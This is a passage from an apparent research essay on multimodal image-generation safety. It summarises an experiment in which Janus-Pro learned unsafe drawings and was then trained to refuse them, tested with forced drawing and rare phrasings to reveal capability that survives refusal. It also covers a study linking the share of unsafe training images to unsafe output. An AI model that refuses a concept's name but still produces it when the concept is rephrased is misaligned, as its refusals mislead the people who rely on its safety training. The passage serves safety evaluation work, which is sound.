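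The experiment in *Modal Aphasia* has part of this design but lacks a matched model without image output. The researchers first fine-tuned Janus-Pro to draw unsafe concepts and then trained it to refuse them. They tested refusals and drawing separately. In the drawing test, they forced the model to start a picture so that a refusal could not hide what it could still draw. They also requested concepts both by their usual names and by rare expressions. A model might learn to refuse a name but still be able to draw the concept.

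Matched comparisons of this kind are practical. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained the same image generator on collections of 100,000 to 8 million images, varying the share of unsafe ones from 0 to 9.6 per cent. For a fixed amount of training, how often the generator made unsafe pictures depended on that share, not on the absolute number of unsafe images. After the team removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6 per cent of the output was still unsafe. A text encoder with safety training lowered this to 9.6 per cent. Their generator produces no text, so the study does not show how adding a modality affects safety. But the same approach would work if researchers varied the types of output the model produces instead of its training data. A first version would not need a large company's budget if it used a starting model as small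 as Tar-1.5B's.
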